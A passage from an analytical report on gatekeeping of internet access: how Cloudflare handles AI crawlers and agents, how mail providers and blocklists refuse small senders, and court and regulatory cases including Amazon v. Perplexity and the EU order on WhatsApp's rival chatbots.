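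The official directory gives a fairer but tiny sample. If all 56 Smithery servers were among the 65 on Cloudflare, then 9 of the other 20 (45 per cent) were also on Cloudflare. Those 20 alone have an HHI of about 2,750. Twenty servers on twenty different networks would still score 500, because each would hold 5 per cent of the market. Akiwate and colleagues subtract that minimum in their own measure, and doing the same here leaves about 2,250. That is still high, but with only 20 servers the true share on Cloudflare could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds.

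Sohail's main worry is that a fault at one company would disable most agents' tools at once. The study's finding about gatekeeping concerns Smithery, where 53 of 56 servers required a login before revealing which tools they offered, and none showed them to an unknown visitor. Seven of the other 20 servers were open. Smithery puts its own login service in front of the servers it hosts, so its customers get the restriction whether or not they think about it. Sohail adds that developers who choose Smithery may also be those who would have required a login anyway.

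### Cloudflare's dealings with AI companies

Concentration matters more because Cloudflare, the dominant gatekeeper, has several stakes in who gets through. Its first list of signed agents included its own remote browser, Browser Rendering, alongside rival products from Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and Lee called the outside members partners. Cloudflare has also given Verified status to its own URL Scanner, which runs on Browser Rendering. That decision fits Cloudflare's rules, since a single operator directs URL Scanner and the service signs its requests with its own key. A rival's product could qualify on the same grounds, but Cloudflare would decide whether it did.

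Payment is a second tie between Cloudflare and AI companies. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Cloudflare was replacing its scheme for charging AI companies for each page they fetch. The new scheme, "Pay Per Use", pays publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. Its first partners were two AI search firms, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Cloudflare thus controls some AI companies' access to content and also helps arrange their payments for it. Nobody has shown that it favors these partners over their competitors, and Perplexity lost its Verified status despite being a customer.

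A better-documented case of one group of companies getting different treatment came in September 2026, when Cloudflare gave the "Accountable" label to Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers, which collect data for both search and AI training. According to The Next Web, combining the two jobs gave Google roughly twice the data access of its AI rivals. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* noted at the time that Cloudflare's July plan had favoured companies that used separate crawlers for search and training.

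Rijo sets out what replaced that plan. A site owner who doesn't want AI companies to train on the site now has three degrees of refusal:

- **Disallow AI Training** writes the refusal into robots.txt. Accountable crawlers may still fetch pages for search, and Cloudflare blocks all other training crawlers, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.
- **Block on pages with ads** stops every training crawler on those pages, the combined ones included.
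- **Block** stops them all across the whole site, which also removes the site from the view of Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's search crawlers.

Under the mildest setting, the site owner asks every company not to train on the site's pages. Cloudflare enforces this against OpenAI by blocking its training crawler. Google's crawler gets the pages, and the owner has to rely on Google not to train on them. Microsoft also gets the pages but does not yet honour the rule, so for now the owner can't rely on it not to train on them.

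A practical defence of the arrangement is that sites can't block a combined crawler for one use and allow it for another, and that OpenAI's separate search crawler keeps its search access too. Because the exemption depends on disclosure, a smaller search company with a combined crawler could in principle qualify. But the companies that had separated their crawlers, as Cloudflare wanted, now face a technical barrier, while the three that hadn't receive only a request.

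## What small mail operators and bot developers report

Operators who have had mail refused can describe details that don't appear in market shares or server logs, such as the wording of the refusal, the form they had to fill in and how long they waited for an answer. They can't know how many others had no trouble, and people with a grievance write more than others do.

Suppose 10,000 people run their own mail servers, receivers refuse mail from 200 of them, and half of those 200 complain online. If one in a hundred of the other 9,800 reports having no problems, a reader will find 100 complaints and 98 positive posts. The reader might conclude that half of all self-hosters have trouble, when the true figure is 2 per cent.

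### A self-hoster who gave up

In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (2022), Carlos Fenollosa, who blogs about computing for researchers, announced that he had "thrown in the towel". He had started in 1999 with a server at home and paid extra for a permanent IP address. He found that most receivers refused mail from residential addresses, so he moved to a rented server, but his messages still failed to arrive.

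Fenollosa had SPF, DKIM, DMARC, a pointer record and encrypted connections, and he scored ten out of ten on a site that tests mail servers, so the usual explanation for such complaints, a mistake in the sender's settings, probably does not apply to him. He had also joined Google's and Microsoft's programmes for senders. For ten years he had used his address only for personal mail, and he says it never sent any spam. He tried new addresses from reputable hosts, filled in request forms and wrote to the operators of some blocklists, but none of this worked.

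He blames public and private blocklists, but he is inferring this from missing mail, since nobody told him why it went missing. He also believes that large providers delete some messages on arrival, with no bounce and no copy in the spam folder, to save the cost of filtering them. A sender can't easily distinguish this from mail landing in a spam folder that nobody opens. In a footnote, he half-jokingly withdrew a further accusation that the providers do this to weaken competitors.

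Fenollosa then pointed his domain's MX records at one of the large providers, because he regarded paying a relay service just to send his mail as a racket. So in at least one case, because other servers didn't trust a person's outgoing mail, he moved his mailbox to a big provider too.

He proposed that receivers ban an address for ten minutes after its first spam, then for a day, a week and a month. He also proposed that they stop blocklisting whole ranges of addresses, send postmasters a daily notice instead of deleting mail silently, and give honest operators a way to appeal, even if appealing required paperwork or a fee.

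The graduated ban fits Google's finding that most abusive addresses misbehave only briefly. But it has the weakness that Friedman and Resnick identified in names that are easy to replace. A spammer who rents a thousand addresses and uses each one once would never face more than the ten-minute ban. Spammers could exploit the daily notice too, because it would help them learn which of their messages had failed.

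### Operators whose mail arrives

When the technology site Hackaday reported Fenollosa's post, its readers disagreed about how typical his experience was. One had run a server for more than 20 years and been blocked once. That reader learned of the block only because a friend had stopped getting messages, and the hosting company persuaded Microsoft to lift it in a couple of days. Another reader found that Gmail accepted mail from a server with only an SPF record.

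Others had the same experience as Fenollosa. One reader ran a club's mailing list with about ten Gmail subscribers, and Google began rejecting its messages even though Google's own tools showed no fault. Other operators have learned to cope. One asks recipients to find the message in the spam folder and click "not spam", which solves the problem at Gmail and Microsoft within two days and is needed about once a year. Iqbal and colleagues found the same effect at Gmail but a much weaker one at Outlook.

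The satisfied operators often have advantages that beginners lack. In *I'm not seeing it*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, dskoll (2025) reported running a mail server for decades and considered most of the problems solvable. dskoll had also owned an email security company for 19 years. Someone who replied had hosted mail for over 20 years, changed hosting arrangements at least half a dozen times, and noticed no delivery problems for a decade. This operator still chooses Gmail for business ventures, because colleagues forgive an outage at Google but blame the person who runs a private server when it goes down.

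Care and experience don't always get mail delivered. Another LWN reader, with more than 25 years of experience and what they describe as a proper set-up, can send mail to most of the world but not to certain large systems that block their internet provider's entire address range. No other provider where they live is suitable.

Long-time operators who are satisfied with their mail servers are also a biased sample, since those who gave up no longer have working servers to post about. Their experience is a poor guide to what happens to a new server.

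*You should self-host your mail server* (2026) is a more recent success story. Its author, who runs a small IT firm that moves customers off Gmail and Microsoft, describes leaving Google Workspace and mainly discusses incoming spam. A language model on a local machine now estimates how likely each message is to be spam and gives a reason. If this works as well as the author says, it weakens one of the large providers' advantages, because the model can judge a message by reading it, without seeing millions of other people's mail. The filter doesn't improve the reputation of outgoing mail, for which the author recommends getting a clean address, setting up the DNS records correctly and testing them.

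### Why surveys don't settle it

One LWN reader compared complaints about self-hosting to restaurant reviews, which unhappy customers are more likely to write, and noted "a dearth of data". Surveys haven't filled the gap. Mailgun's survey on staying out of spam covered senders in general, and IBM gives no sample size for it. Ramanathan and colleagues reported their sample, but they asked network operators about blocking others, not about being blocked.

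A researcher could use DNS records to draw a fair sample. Berezin's count for July 2026 classes about 148,000 popular domains as self-hosted. The researcher could pick 1,000 of them at random and ask the operators whether Gmail or Outlook had refused their ordinary mail in the past year. If the true share were 5 per cent, the survey's estimate would usually be within 1.4 percentage points of it, provided that most of the operators replied. The researcher would also need to contact domains that were self-hosted in older records but have since moved to a provider, or the survey would miss people like Fenollosa.

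### Refusals by Microsoft and Google

In 2026, senders documented repeated refusals by Microsoft's consumer mail service, which handles outlook.com, hotmail.com, live.com and msn.com. In January, Levinson (2026, *Microsoft contact*) asked a mailing list of network operators whether anyone knew a person at Microsoft who could help. His company, LeapAP, could no longer send mail from its app to users with those addresses, although it had a dedicated sending address at a professional mailing service.

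The problem became widespread on 23 February. *Delayed email to Microsoft* (2026), a public log kept by the small mail host MXroute, is unusually informative because it counts successes as well as failures. Over 17 hours MXroute delivered 46,549 messages to Microsoft and handed another 3,256 to a backup relay because Microsoft kept delaying them. The relayed messages made up 6.5 per cent of the total, about thirty times the share of legitimate mail that Outlook refused in Postmastery's benchmark for late 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Postmastery counted final refusals for clients who pay for help with delivery, and some of MXroute's delayed messages probably arrived through the relay.

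Microsoft told MXroute that it had limited the server because of the server's reputation. MXroute sent thousands of lines of logs, and Microsoft's support staff kept denying that anything was wrong. The refusals ended after about two days, when MXroute says Microsoft deployed a fix. SparkPost, a large sending service, reported in its notice *Microsoft Mail Delivery Delays and Temporary Rejections* (2026) that Microsoft had confirmed further corrections on the night of 26 February.

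Slashdot's *Emails To Outlook.com Rejected By Faulty Or Overzealous Blocking Rules* (2026) quotes a report by The Register that mentions similar experiences at a server sending notices for Estonia's public libraries and at an email provider for health workers. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Draws Internet Ire Over Wave of Email Blocking*, acknowledged a "temporary rate-limit issue" that might be slowing some messages incorrectly. The company said the issue affected only bulk and promotional mailers and mail sent through platforms other than Microsoft 365. The second group includes anyone who runs their own mail server.

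A dispute in March was harder to judge. Jackson (2026) reported in *Microsoft Domain Blacklist Causes Email Problems for UK ISP Zen Internet* that Microsoft had blocked some of the British provider's mail servers for more than a week and kept telling Zen that its addresses were "not eligible for mitigation". Jackson noted that these blocks often follow real abuse, such as criminals hijacking customers' machines, and one reader argued that the abuse must be continuing because Microsoft had kept the block in place. But a representative of Aquiss, a smaller provider, commented that Microsoft had also delayed all of Aquiss's mail while denying it. Aquiss solved the problem by moving its mail servers to new addresses.

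dmarcian's *Outlook.com is rejecting some mail from domains with no DMARC record* (2026) reports that refusals citing authentication began on 5 November. dmarcian, which sells DMARC services, found that small senders were affected too, although Microsoft's published rule covers only bulk senders. Some refused messages arrived on a second attempt, which a fixed new rule would not explain. Two days later, Windows Forum's *Outlook.com and Hotmail Reject Emails With 550 Errors* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not confirmed a policy change or a cause.

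Senders get less evidence when Google files their mail as spam than when it refuses it. IBM describes the case of Study Hall, a journalism jobs newsletter with some 50,000 subscribers. A few months after the payment company OutVoice bought the newsletter, its open rate fell from around 80 per cent to 10 per cent, and some copies carried phishing warnings. OutVoice's co-founder Issa Diao filled in Google's appeal form but never got a clear reply. The newsletter began reaching inboxes again three or four months later, and Diao still doesn't know what went wrong.

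Bouncer, a company that checks mailing lists for other firms, had a similar collapse and identified a likely cause. It had sent little mail over the summer, then wrote to everyone at once from new addresses before its holiday sale, and more recipients than usual reported it as spam. A filter had grounds to treat the mail as suspicious, even though Bouncer had done nothing dishonest. In both cases, subscribers didn't open messages they couldn't see, and the filter could treat that as further evidence that the mail was unwanted, which made recovery harder.

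### What a refused sender learns

Microsoft usually gives a reason for a refusal, but senders have found several of its standard answers misleading.

| Microsoft's wording | What senders found |
|---|---|
| "part of their network is on our block list" | The block may cover a whole range or only the sender's own address |
| "temporarily rate limited due to IP reputation" | In some cases no mail got through at all |
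| "Message lacks SPF/DKIM/DMARC Auth Records" | Domains with working SPF and DKIM received it |
| "Nothing was detected to prevent your mail" from arriving | A standard automated reply to senders whose mail Microsoft is refusing |
| "Not qualified for mitigation" | Microsoft's staff often lift the block if the sender writes back |

Much of this evidence comes from *Microsoft Blacklist* (2020), a guide by the German hosting company Hetzner, revised in June 2026. Hetzner has an interest because its customers' mail is refused, but it has also handled many cases. It calls Microsoft's lists "not very transparent" and reports many false positives. According to Hetzner, Microsoft now blocks fewer whole ranges of IP addresses and more often limits how much each address can send. The limit can be extremely low for an address that rarely sends mail to Outlook users. A choir that normally sends them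 a few messages a week could exceed it by announcing a concert. The block lifts automatically after a few days if the choir stops writing to Outlook users.

Microsoft offers senders two free monitoring tools, but both are least useful to the smallest senders. One shows complaint rates and traffic, but only for addresses that send Microsoft's consumer service more than 100 messages a day. The other forwards messages that recipients marked as junk, but only about one in every 1,000, so a sender with 200 complaints has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none of them. A reader told The Register that his company belonged to the forwarding programme and had never received a report, which he took as evidence of a clean record. The low forwarding rate may be the reason, so the lack of reports did not show that the record was clean.

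Senders can also appeal through the wrong channel. Tolenaar (2026), in *IP 208.122.213.26 blocked S3150*, asked for help on Microsoft's forum in May after eight days of refusals. His small community platform sent only a few notifications and passed every authentication check. He had used Microsoft's delisting page several times, but the confirmation email never came. A volunteer adviser told him that Microsoft had listed the whole range and that he needed a different form, because consumer and business addresses have separate blocklists. An automated answer on the same page said that outside senders typically can't open a support ticket for Microsoft 365 and should ask a recipient to open one, which would be difficult for a sender whose messages aren't reaching the recipient.

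### Getting off a list

Hetzner advises refused senders to persist. An automated check almost always rejects the first request, but if the sender replies, a member of staff reviews the case and usually removes the block. Either the automated check is often wrong or the staff are lenient. In both cases, senders who accept the first refusal stay blocked. Microsoft warns that its support team may not be able to help senders who don't comply with its policies.

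If all else fails, Hetzner recommends switching to a new address, as Aquiss found. Spammers can do the same, and the advice encourages honest operators to act like them.

Spamhaus' published removal procedure gives the deciding role to the sender's hosting company. Under its *Frequently asked questions*, an operator on the main blocklist must identify the problem, fix it permanently, and then convince the abuse desk of the internet provider responsible for the address. Only that provider can request removal. Spamhaus won't consider removing the address from its other lists until the provider has resolved the main listing.

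This is reasonable, since a spammer will promise anything and a provider has its own reputation to protect. But it leaves customers stuck if their provider is indifferent. Russ Watson, a New Zealand reader of APNIC's blog, reported that receivers had refused his firm's mail because of the surrounding block of 8,192 addresses, though the firm's own address was clean. He said that his provider wasn't interested and blamed the firm.

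An operator can also be blocklisted without doing anything wrong. IBM reports that researchers in 2025 got Spamhaus to list a legitimate mail server by sending three messages to its spam traps, addresses that exist only to catch spammers. Spamhaus puts its false positive rate at 0.02 per cent, which outsiders would have trouble checking.

Watson found his address range on only one blocklist, one of UCEPROTECT's. According to IBM, UCEPROTECT charges 89 to 449 Swiss francs per address for faster removal. Few receivers appear to use its lists, so the listing may not have caused Watson's delivery problems. A desperate sender may pay for removal without any improvement in delivery.

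The internet's technical community has published guidelines on such fees. A draft by Lewis and Sergeant, quoted by CircleID (2011), accepts that a list may charge the receivers who consult it, but warns that charging the people on it "steers perilously close to notions of extortion". The final version, summarised in Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012), advises receivers to avoid lists that charge for delisting. It also asks list operators to publish their criteria for listing and removal and to answer requests quickly.

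Nobody enforces these guidelines. Spamhaus's written procedure partly meets them. The guidelines cover only public lists, so they don't apply to the private lists of the large mailbox providers, which caused most of the problems described here.

### Bot developers and small browsers

Companies that run bots made similar complaints to Cloudflare. Laxman reports that they described a "black box" and that, before August 2026, they had to email support to ask whether anyone had looked at an application. An operator that moved its address list or started signing requests had to fill in the whole form again and create a new entry. Laxman doesn't say how many operators Cloudflare spoke to, and Cloudflare was announcing a remedy, so it had reason to stress the complaints that the remedy answers.

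Bot operators can now edit an entry or cancel a pending application with Cloudflare, and a rejection comes with steps to take before resubmitting. Seeing how Cloudflare has categorised a bot could matter more than getting it accepted, because a search crawler labelled as a training bot may lose access to many pages with ads. On paper, Cloudflare now gives applicants clearer answers than Microsoft gives mail senders.

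The improvement is limited to the directory, where an operator in good standing still can't see how individual sites treat its bot. Cloudflare plans to show this, and later to let operators ask sites for access, but it has given no date for either, according to PPC Land.

BotBase also suits software that runs on a company's own servers better than software that runs on users' computers. A company that fetches news feeds from its servers can publish their addresses or sign its requests. The developer of a desktop feed reader can do neither, because the requests come from thousands of home connections and a private key shipped inside the program would soon be exposed. A small independent browser has the same difficulty, even though a person operates it and it isn't a bot.

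Cloudflare has a separate tool, the *Bot Feedback Loop*, that lets a website report when Cloudflare has mistaken a person using a browser or an app for an automated visitor. Cloudflare uses these reports to train its next detection model. Only Enterprise customers who buy bot management can file them, so a browser developer whose users keep failing Cloudflare's checks would have to persuade one of those customers to report the error. The owner of a blog on the free plan couldn't report it even if willing. Similarly, Microsoft's forum told blocked mail senders to find a recipient who would complain for them.

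### Who hears an appeal

In all of these systems, the organisation that made the decision also reviews it. Microsoft's staff reconsider its blocks, and Cloudflare's staff assess the bots that fail its automated checks. Spamhaus says the Spamhaus Project alone controls what goes on its lists, so the company that distributes them can't remove an entry.

Diao, whose newsletter went to spam for months, wanted only a helpline and a minute or two with a person. A faster internal review would have satisfied him, and Hetzner's experience suggests it would correct many of Microsoft's errors. It would help less in a case like Zen's, where the provider and Microsoft disagreed about the facts and only Microsoft could see the evidence. An independent reviewer could examine that evidence in confidence, without showing spammers how the filter works. Neither the mail providers nor Cloudflare offer independent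 review, so a sender or developer who wants an outsider to decide has to go to a court or regulator.

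## What courts and regulators have decided

Senders have sued companies that run mail filters since the 2000s, and in the United States the companies have nearly always won. A lawsuit tests a complaint better than a blog post does because the defendant can respond, but few of these cases reached trial. American judges often end a case on a motion to dismiss, where they assume that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and ask only whether it describes a violation of the law. A sender can lose at that stage without the court deciding whether the filter was wrong.

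### The American immunity for filtering

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but subsection (c)(2) also protects companies that block material. Paragraph (A) covers a provider that acts in good faith to restrict material it "considers to be" obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Paragraph (B) covers anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict such material, and doesn't mention good faith. Gmail's spam folder falls most naturally under (A), and a blocklist or an antivirus program under (B).

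Because the test is what the provider considers objectionable, a false positive is not unlawful in itself. If Gmail files a choir's concert announcement as spam, the choir would have to show that Google acted in bad faith, and a badly tuned filter isn't bad faith. The choir would also need a legal claim. Senders have no general right to have their mail delivered, so they usually claim that the filter interfered with their business relationships.

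The bulk mailer e360Insight lost on this immunity in 2008, when a federal judge in Chicago ruled for the internet provider Comcast, which had blocked its mail. e360 had also sued Spamhaus in 2006 for putting it on its blocklist. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, maintained that an American court had no power over it and withdrew from the case, so the judge gave e360 a default judgment of $11.7 million and an injunction. He refused e360's request to have Spamhaus's domain name suspended, a step that would have broken the lookups that mail servers around the world relied on.

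Spamhaus then returned to appeal, and in 2007 the appeals court threw out the award because the trial judge had not examined e360's losses. When he did, he reduced it to $27,002, and in 2011 the appeals court cut it to three dollars, one for each claim. e360 had once put its losses at more than $130 million, but when Spamhaus was back to dispute the damages, e360 couldn't prove what the undelivered mail had cost it. e360 formally won, but because Spamhaus had defaulted, no court considered whether e360 was a spammer or whether the listing was a mistake.

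In 2011, a judge in California dismissed two suits by Holomaxx, a company that sent marketing mail for its clients, against Microsoft and Yahoo for refusing its messages. Holomaxx said that its mail was lawful and that neither company would properly explain the refusals. The judge held that Holomaxx had offered nothing to suggest bad faith and had cited no law obliging a provider to discuss its reasons in detail or offer a remedy. He added that such a duty would run against Congress's wish to encourage filtering. The decision binds no other court, but Fenollosa, Diao and the other operators in the previous section would be in the same position if they sued in the United States.

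The Republican National Committee came closer with its 2022 suit, which alleged that Gmail sent its fundraising mail to spam at the end of each month, when campaigns raise the most money. The suit cited Iqbal and colleagues' experiment with 102 mailboxes. In 2023 a federal judge in California called the question of bad faith close but found that the party's facts fell short. He let the party amend its complaint, then dismissed the new version for good in 2024. The Federal Election Commission rejected a complaint that the filter amounted to an illegal gift to Democratic campaigns, accepting that Google ran it for commercial reasons. Neither the court nor the commission examined Gmail's signals, so the cause of the gap that Iqbal and colleagues measured remains unknown.

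In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made the same complaint in a letter to Google's parent company, Alphabet. He cited press reports that Gmail blocked Republican mail while delivering similar Democratic mail, and warned that partisan filtering could break the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The letter contains no findings. Unlike the earlier suits, it treats the people who miss the mail as the injured party, which avoids the sender's difficulty in proving a right to delivery. This theory would still have to overcome Section 230, which has no general exception for civil suits by the FTC.

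### Blocking a competitor

One plaintiff, Enigma Software, has overcome Section 230 immunity. Its rival Malwarebytes makes software that finds unwanted programs on people's computers. In 2016 Malwarebytes widened its criteria and began flagging Enigma's products as potentially unwanted, which Enigma alleged was done to take its customers. The trial court at first dismissed the case under Section 230, relying on an earlier ruling that had given makers of blocking software broad protection.

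The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California and much of the western United States, reversed that decision in 2019 by two votes to one. It held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover a competitor's product that a company blocks for anticompetitive reasons. The dissenting judge objected that the statute contains no such exception. Security companies also worried that the maker of a shady clean-up program could describe itself as a competitor of the firm that flags it. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2020. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived most of Enigma's claims a second time, holding that the words "malicious" and "threat", applied to a rival's software, are statements of fact that a court can test.

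The rulings mean only that a company accused of blocking a rival may have to answer with evidence. Neither found that Malwarebytes had acted from the motive Enigma alleged. A small mail host such as MXroute competes with Microsoft for customers, so it could try the same argument over refused mail. But it would need facts that point to such a motive, and a faulty rate limit that Microsoft corrected after two days doesn't point to one.

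### Why Gmail is not a gatekeeper in EU law

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses "gatekeeper" as a legal term for companies whose services are an important gateway between businesses and consumers, and puts special duties on them. The Commission presumes that a service is a gateway if its owner is large enough and the service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and 10,000 business users a year. The owner can try to rebut the presumption.

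Gmail and Outlook.com met the thresholds, but in September 2023 the Commission accepted that neither was a gateway. Email's open protocol was central to the argument because it lets a business reach every Gmail user from any mail service. By contrast, a business cannot get into an iPhone owner's app store without dealing with Apple.

The Commission's reasoning covers whether a business has to become Google's customer, but not whether its message gets past Google's filter after reaching Google's server. The reasoning would be adequate if mailbox providers delivered every message.

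A different decision might have changed little for small senders. The DMA's duty to offer fair terms of access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, and its special duty for messaging services is to work with other services, which email already does. The DMA would not have entitled anyone to a reason for a refusal. Its list of covered services doesn't name CDNs, so to designate a company like Cloudflare, the Commission would have to treat it as a cloud computing service.

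### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on AI agents concerns a platform, Amazon, that blocked visitors to its own site. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an AI assistant that can shop on request. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

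In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification. It also said that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security, and that Comet didn't offer shoppers the option to add an item to an existing delivery. Amazon sued in November.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on California's equivalent. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. To sue under the part Amazon used, a company must show at least $5,000 of loss. Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case about a company that logged in to Facebook using passwords its customers had given it. According to Mondaq, a legal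 news site, the court ruled that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though the users had consented, and that visits after a formal warning were unauthorised.

In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, applied that rule to AI agents and ordered Perplexity to stop. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The order had little effect because the appeals court suspended it while considering the case (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

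On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which follows the path of the data:

1. The user's browser asks Amazon for a page and receives it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step on the page.
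4. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's machines never contact Amazon's. The court then considered whether Perplexity entered Amazon's computers through the assistant. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were directing the assistant inside customers' accounts, so the assistant's actions were Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address. The court decided that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers, because the user is the one who enters and the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

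The judges also considered the legal risk to users. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for civil suits, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity was violating the CFAA, its customers might be criminally liable for helping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, particularly welcomed this reasoning and wrote that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully small developers.

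### What the user's permission is worth

The court did not decide whether a customer's permission lets an agent act on a platform that forbids it. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges never considered whether Perplexity had authorisation, because authorisation matters only for someone who has accessed the computer. They also left open whether Amazon had shown enough loss, whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law, and whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as the one accessing the computer.

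*Power Ventures* therefore still applies to a company that logs in from its own servers. The folding-table assistant in the earlier example is one such case, because helper.example runs the browser on its own machines. If the shop told helper.example to stay out of customers' accounts, the user's consent might not be a defence. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes a higher legal risk for agents that don't work through the user's own computer. Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents use.

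That advice could work against the identity schemes CDNs are building, which suit agents on an operator's server better than agents on a home computer. Hacking law in the western United States is currently more favorable to agents that are harder to identify.

In a footnote quoted in comments on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service with users. So a shopper who sends an agent to Amazon may be breaking a contract, even though neither the shopper nor Perplexity is a hacker. Eric Goldman, the law professor who wrote the comments, is uncomfortable both with strict enforcement of such terms, which could make people liable for visiting a site without checking whether they're allowed to, and with ignoring them, which would leave site owners who have clearly refused access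 without legal help. He also expects site owners to claim more control than they need, as they have in the past.

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity. Its August opinion had said that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, which relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of having told the appeals court something that server evidence contradicts. The trial court has not yet tested this accusation. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, the accusation bears directly on the August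 ruling, which depends on the path the data takes.

### Blocking without a lawsuit

The court refused to make Perplexity stay away from Amazon, but Amazon remains free to put up its own barriers to agents. On the evening of 20 September 2026, it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and that it had first asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant.

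According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that the agent doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and uses them from secure storage. Amazon also told Business Insider that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. That objection would apply equally to an agent that signed every request and kept passwords safe.

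Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants that have agreed to take part. It had earlier used almost the same wording about Comet. The comparison fits a service that takes orders in its own name and sends them on. It is weaker for an assistant that fills the basket in the customer's account, which is closer to a friend doing the shopping. But a friend would be recognisable as a visitor, and Amazon says Comet passed itself off as an ordinary shopper.

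In 2017 a judge in California ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking bots run by hiQ, a small company that collected public profiles and sold analyses of them to employers. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019 and again in 2022, partly because hiQ would probably have gone out of business without the data. The order was temporary and covered pages that anyone could read without logging in. The court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a judgment against hiQ. A shopping agent needs access to the customer's account, so it would have a harder case than hiQ had.

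### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Europe's main case concerns a ban on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp by Meta, which was itself blocked in the Muse dispute. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface that Meta runs, and AI companies had used it to let people chat with their assistants inside the app. According to a Commission text carried by 1848, Meta changed the terms on 15 October 2025 to ban other companies' general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026, which would leave only Meta AI.

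Italy's competition authority was the first to impose interim measures on Meta, in December 2025, before the ban took effect. The Commission, which had opened its own case that month, left Italy out of its first set of objections because the Italian authority had already acted, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. In March 2026 Meta readmitted its rivals but charged them a fee. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms in force before October 2025.

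The order rests on three findings in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). First, WhatsApp appears to have been dominant among consumer messaging apps in Europe since at least January 2023. Second, Meta appears to have abused that position by closing infrastructure that it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them, and the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. Third, waiting would be risky because smaller companies and newcomers can challenge the large ones only while the market for assistants is still forming.

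A gatekeeper of agents would probably use the same defences as Meta. Meta argued that its rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that their chatbots strained its systems, and that letting them back in for a fee restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in the full decision it later published, which MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises. Meta also complained that OpenAI and other very large companies now use for free a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, told Chan and other reporters that the fee was too high for rivals to sustain, but she gave no figure, so outsiders can't judge that claim.

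The Commission's decision finds only that Meta broke the law "at first sight." An interim order requires no more than an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The order lasts until the Commission makes a final decision or until June 2029. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. This is only the second such order under the current rules. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* cites the precedent of an earlier order, issued against the data company IMS Health in 2001, which the court suspended.

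The point of acting early was speed, but the order still came 145 days after the ban took effect. A start-up that depended on WhatsApp could have lost most of its users by then. Italy's authority avoided this delay by acting within about ten weeks of Meta's announcement.

The order depended largely on WhatsApp's apparent dominance and on Meta having let these companies in before shutting them out, so it doesn't mean that every platform must admit every AI system. Amazon told Perplexity from the beginning to stay out, so a complaint about its store would have to rest on other grounds. The disputes also involve different activities, since a chatbot on WhatsApp answers people who choose to message it and doesn't log in as one of them.

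### Google's crawlers and other official work

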